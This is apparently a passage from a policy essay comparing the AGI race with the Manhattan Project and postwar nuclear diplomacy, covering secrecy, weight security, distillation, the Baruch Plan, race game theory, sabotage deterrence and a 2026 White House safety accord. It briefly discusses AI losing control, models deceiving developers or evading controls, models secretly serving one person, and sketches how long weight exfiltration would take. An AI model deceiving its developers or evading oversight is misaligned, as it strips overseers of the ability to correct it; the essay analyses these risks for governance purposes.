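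Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts to control nuclear weapons, found that secrecy can badly damage deliberation within governments and the trust that countries need to cooperate. In September 1945, Vannevar Bush told Truman that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

AI companies already face this conflict when outsiders assess them. METR's assessment of Anthropic was better than no outside check, because METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted. But other experts can't find errors in evidence they haven't seen, and Anthropic chose what to redact. A secret government project would need assessors who had full access and reported to someone outside the project, such as a committee of Congress. Truman's committee might have done that job if it had been allowed to continue its inquiry.

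### What AI developers can hide

| What a rival might want | Can a developer hide it? |
|---|---|
| Weights of an unreleased model | Yes, with strong security, though perhaps not from a determined state |
| Training methods | For a while, but staff carry them in their heads |
| Proof that a new ability is possible | Only until the developer demonstrates or sells it |
| Large data centres | Hardly, because of their size and power use |
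| Answers from a released model | No, since customers pay for them |
| Published weights | No, and the developer cannot take them back |

Weights are in one respect easier to guard than ideas, because the files are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If a data centre allowed only one megabyte a second to leave, a thief would need:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

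That would give guards a chance to notice, although a thief could compress the file or carry it out on a disk. A new training method may fit into a few sentences, and a researcher who changes jobs will still remember it. Compartmentalization could slow such leaks, but it would also stop researchers from combining ideas, which was Szilard's complaint.

A successful product shows rivals that something is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima did. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with similar scores on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published both the weights and a description of its method, so a way to train such a model was public about four months after OpenAI's preview.

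Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from Claude for this purpose. Companies can block suspicious accounts and hide a model's full reasoning, but they cannot stop distillation completely while they sell access to the public. A sealed government project could stop it, but would have to give up most of the income and user feedback that companies get from their products.

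In 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models. That gap measures how long open-weight developers take to imitate released models. It leaves out the leading companies' unreleased models, which outsiders cannot use, distil or study. These companies' lead over open-weight developers is therefore probably longer than public comparisons suggest, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

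Export controls on chips can preserve part of a lead even after a secret gets out, although some chips get past them. A developer that has copied a method still needs computing power to train a model with it, and one that has stolen weights needs chips to serve many users or run thousands of agents. But a rival with few chips could still run a stolen model on a small scale, which might be enough for a cyberattack.

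An AGI project would be hard to hide entirely. A training run on the scale that Berg and Ho described would be visible to satellites and power companies. AI companies already publish little about their best models, so silence alone would reveal less than it did in 1940. But rivals would probably notice if several hundred well-known researchers left their jobs and moved to a guarded site.

### When secrecy buys useful time

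A rough estimate of the lead that a secret provides is:

lead = time until the rival learns the secret + time the rival then needs to use it

For the plutonium bomb, the first part was about 3 months and the second about 46. For a new AI training method, one might combine Ord's range of 2 to 24 months with about four months for a large training run:

2 + 4 = 6 months

24 + 4 = 28 months

DeepSeek needed only about four months in total to follow o1, so even the lower figure may be too high for a method that a company has already turned into a product. For stolen weights, the second part could take only days if the thief already has enough chips.

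Secrecy is therefore most useful when rivals do not yet know that a result is possible, would struggle to find it on their own, and lack the equipment to use it quickly. An unreleased model held by a country with many more chips than its rivals could meet all three conditions for a time, but a widely sold chatbot meets none of them for long.

Extra months of secrecy improve safety only if someone uses them to reduce the risk. A company that finds its new model can break into common software could keep the model private for three months while software makers repair the flaws it has found, though the company would have to tell them about those flaws. If the company instead spent the three months building a more powerful model, it would extend its lead without making anyone safer.

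The two kinds of secret also call for different rules. Model weights and detailed instructions for building weapons are worth strict protection, since most safety researchers do not need copies and a leak would be hard to reverse. Evidence that a model deceives its developers or evades their controls is worth sharing, because other companies need it to avoid the same failure and hiding it would do little to slow a rival.

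## What the winner gains and who controls the result

The value of a technological lead depends on what its holder can do with it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. This four-year monopoly is the closest precedent for the position some people expect the first country with superintelligence to hold.

### Four years with the only bomb

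Some American leaders expected the bomb to change diplomacy. According to the Department of Energy, General Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* reports that at a London reception in September 1945, Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he didn't stop stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket".

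The threat did not work. When the foreign ministers met again in Moscow that December, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. By then Byrnes had realised the bomb was not helping him and accepted a plan for international control, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

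The American nuclear monopoly was more useful for defence. American troops were going home, and all Western military strategies against a possible Soviet attack relied on the bomb, according to Warren and Siracusa's *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly* (2021). But the monopoly did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that began in June.

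The United States did not use its bombs to preserve the monopoly either. Several generals and journalists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons President Truman did not attack. The public was tired of war, officials thought they had years left, and planners did not know where the Soviet atomic sites were. An attack would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe. The United States also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948.

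The American nuclear monopoly therefore fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Superintelligence might not have the same limits, because a developer could copy a model onto every chip it owned, while each bomb needed newly made plutonium or uranium. But the shortage of bombs was only one reason for American restraint, and a country with superintelligence might be just as reluctant to start a war.

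### The plan to give up the bomb

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out how an international body could control atomic energy. Acheson's consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including Oppenheimer, finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in March. They rejected a ban enforced only by inspectors, who would have to prove that a country was misusing a plant it was allowed to own. They proposed that only an international authority own plants able to make bomb material, so that any such plant in national hands would be a clear warning.

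The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants. It would spread the plants among several countries, so no country would have all of them if the system broke down. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch made the plan tougher and more favourable to private business, and presented it in June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order of concessions.

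| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous work | An international authority, including all uranium mining | The authority, but private companies may mine and refine | Each country, under a ban on bombs |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In the last stage | In the last stage, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
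| What happens to violators | Other countries have time to respond | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto remains |

In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The commission survived until 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026).

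The order of the stages was a basic obstacle to agreement. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know the state of their research or the size of their uranium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up its bombs. The United States could then have left the agreement with its bombs and a better idea of what to attack. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs without a reliable way to check that nobody else was building any.

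Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto, although Acheson and others thought it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty and began making bombs, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb, and many American officials were too confident of their lead to worry about an arms race.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved international control of nuclear weapons. They do find it somewhat encouraging that a frightening technology and a recent war turned an extreme idea into official American policy within a year. But some supporters wanted a deal only if the United States gave up nothing important, and they dropped the idea once the Soviets refused. Domestic politics also affected the choice of negotiator, and Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch.

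Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two equally strong powers could have found a fair exchange more easily in 1946. That condition is closer to being met for AI, because Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, so each country has something similar to give up. Other conditions are worse because private companies own the technology, it already has great commercial value, and inspectors would find it harder to monitor. Better AI may also keep adding to a country's power, whereas a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate.

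### The Franck Report

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb tried to influence how the government would use it. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, briefed its staff the next day. Seven of them, including Leo Szilard, formed a committee under the physicist James Franck and finished a report on 11 June.

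The Franck Report predicted that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). It urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it in war. The scientists thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Four days later a panel of senior scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, said it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The Interim Committee confirmed its decision on 21 June. The public could not read the Franck Report until 1946.

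The Chicago scientists were therefore arguing against a decision the committee had already made, and other scientists advised against the Chicago group's main alternative. The Chicago scientists also had no formal role in the decision. In the preamble to *The Franck Report* (1945), they wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy.

Scientists had more influence after the war, when they could speak in public. Many of them campaigned against a bill that the military supported, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. AI researchers today can campaign too, and they can resign or join a competitor. In a sealed national project, they would lose much of that freedom just as the most important decisions were being made.

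### Whether the race defeats itself

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't." He argues that if this is right and China might build it, the United States has to build it first. President Trump has put the idea more simply: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and reply that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

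Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the argument for racing on its own terms. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then argue that a state would have to get past three dangers to win:

1. **War.** China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand the threat, did not know about the project or expected to win the race itself. But if China did not understand the threat, the United States would have less reason to race. A huge project would be hard to hide, and if China expected to win, the race would be too close for the United States to slow down for safety.
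2. **Loss of control.** To gain a decisive lead, a system would probably have to improve so fast that rivals could not catch up. Its developers would then have very little time to learn how to control it.
3. **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

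The United States would need strong security to keep its lead, because spies could otherwise steal the project's work, as Soviet spies did with the bomb. But China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal the work.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that both hold back, but would race if it expected the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the idea with a table of payoffs, but the printed version gives 2 points to a country that holds back alone and 0 to its rival. That would make holding back the better choice in every case, which contradicts their definition. They probably swapped the two numbers. With the numbers corrected, the payoffs to the United States and China, in that order, are:

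| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability p that China will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if:

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

p > 1/9, or about 11 percent

With these payoffs, even weak evidence of Chinese restraint would be enough, so Katzke and Futerman think inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

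The main objection is that the result depends heavily on the numbers. A government that fears domination would probably consider it far worse to hold back alone than to race. If holding back alone were worth −100 instead of 0, the condition would become:

10p − 100 × (1 − p) > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

p > 101/109, or about 93 percent

If a government was confident of controlling superintelligence, it might value winning alone at 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint. It would then race whatever it expected China to do. Katzke and Futerman could answer that such confidence is foolish, and that a race might end in extinction, which is at least as bad as losing. But the trust dilemma would describe leaders' choice only if they believed this. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to explore how self-interest could lead countries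 to a moratorium.

If each government needed to be 93 percent sure of the other, it would need good inspections. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need enormous data centres, and they think inspectors could distinguish it from most civilian AI. Such a distinction is harder to believe in 2026, because the leading companies build their most powerful models for sale, and a data centre can train a new model one month and serve customers the next.

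### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Katzke and Futerman treat an attack on a rival's project as a danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of such an attack could keep the peace. It says the leading AI powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

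Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to keep a crisis under control. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid false alarms.

MAIM is named after and modeled on mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to happen before a project succeeds, when governments may disagree about how close it is. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate only roughly how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, and might attack too early or too late.

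Nuclear deterrence also lasts because each side can protect some of its weapons, for example in submarines. The ability to sabotage AI might disappear if developers made their systems very hard to hack. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. The paper also expects sabotage to slow AI development, not stop it permanently. The Stuxnet computer worm similarly slowed Iran's uranium enrichment, without ending it, when it damaged centrifuges around 2010.

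Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that open attacks are much more likely against weaker countries than between the United States and China.

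Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add that this could change if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. MAIM might therefore fail to discourage the early stages of a race and become dangerous near the end.

### One Western project or several

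A merged national project would look more like a bid for dominance than several companies selling chatbots would, so it might be the first target of sabotage. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh this among other considerations in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They are very unsure of the answer.

| | How one project could help | Why it might not |
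|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | It would have no Western competitor | Its own teams might compete, and regulation could also restrain separate companies |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause | China might merge its own projects, and leaders who had promised to beat China might refuse to pause |
| Security | It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government | It would attract earlier and more determined attacks |
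| Concentration of power | Officials could build in checks and let companies sell access to its models | Nobody else would have the skill and incentive to expose abuses |

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project because of the last row. Competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers, so the public gets access to powerful AI. They also have experts who could notice if a rival had trained its AI to secretly serve one person. A single project could have rules to protect access and accountability, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that would reliably prevent this.

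They think the benefits of merging are probably too small to justify that risk. The government could instead require strong security at several companies and regulate the race between them. If American companies pooled their chips, China might match any advantage by merging its own efforts.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who thought that danger was much greater, and expected competing companies to cut corners on safety, could accept more concentrated power to end the competition. Hadshar and Davidson also say they would be wrong if good regulation of several companies turned out to be unrealistic.

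They also don't think that rising costs will force a merger. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. A leading company might still pull far ahead once AI did most of its research. To limit this, the government could make the company sell older models to its competitors, such as those trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

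They think a project's design matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt and sell them. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. An international project could give other countries votes, as Intelsat did, though a leader that no longer needed its partners could ignore those votes too.

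### The White House accord

For now, the United States has several private developers and relies mostly on their promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump agreed on a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord has four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are due to hire outside auditors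 by 31 December, while the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to apply.

The layers resemble the way large companies check their financial accounts. A well-known weakness of that system is that companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. But the law requires public companies to be audited, whereas an AI company could legally leave the accord.

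The accord's approach to controlling a technology is almost the opposite of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's. The consultants of 1946 did not trust inspectors to police dangerous plants owned by others, whereas the accord leaves the models with their developers and lets the developers hire the inspectors. The accord also differs from the Manhattan Project because the government does not own the work or choose its goals. A chief executive can still decide almost alone to release a model, and Gibbons worries about that kind of sole authority.

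The closest historical model is the American electricity industry between the 1890s and 1907, when private companies built competing systems without state commissions to regulate them. The insurers who funded safety tests had a strong reason to want honest results, since they paid for fire damage. AI auditors will not have to pay for the damage if they approve a dangerous model, unless new laws or contracts make them liable. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would move AI a step closer to the regulation electricity companies faced after 1907.

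Even strict regulation of that kind would not settle who should control a decisive advantage. An electricity company could overcharge a city or start a fire, but it could not use its generators to take over the country. Audits and internal controls can help show whether a company's models obey it. If the models do obey, and one company gets far enough ahead, the accord's four layers would not give Congress, the public or other countries a vote on what that company does next.
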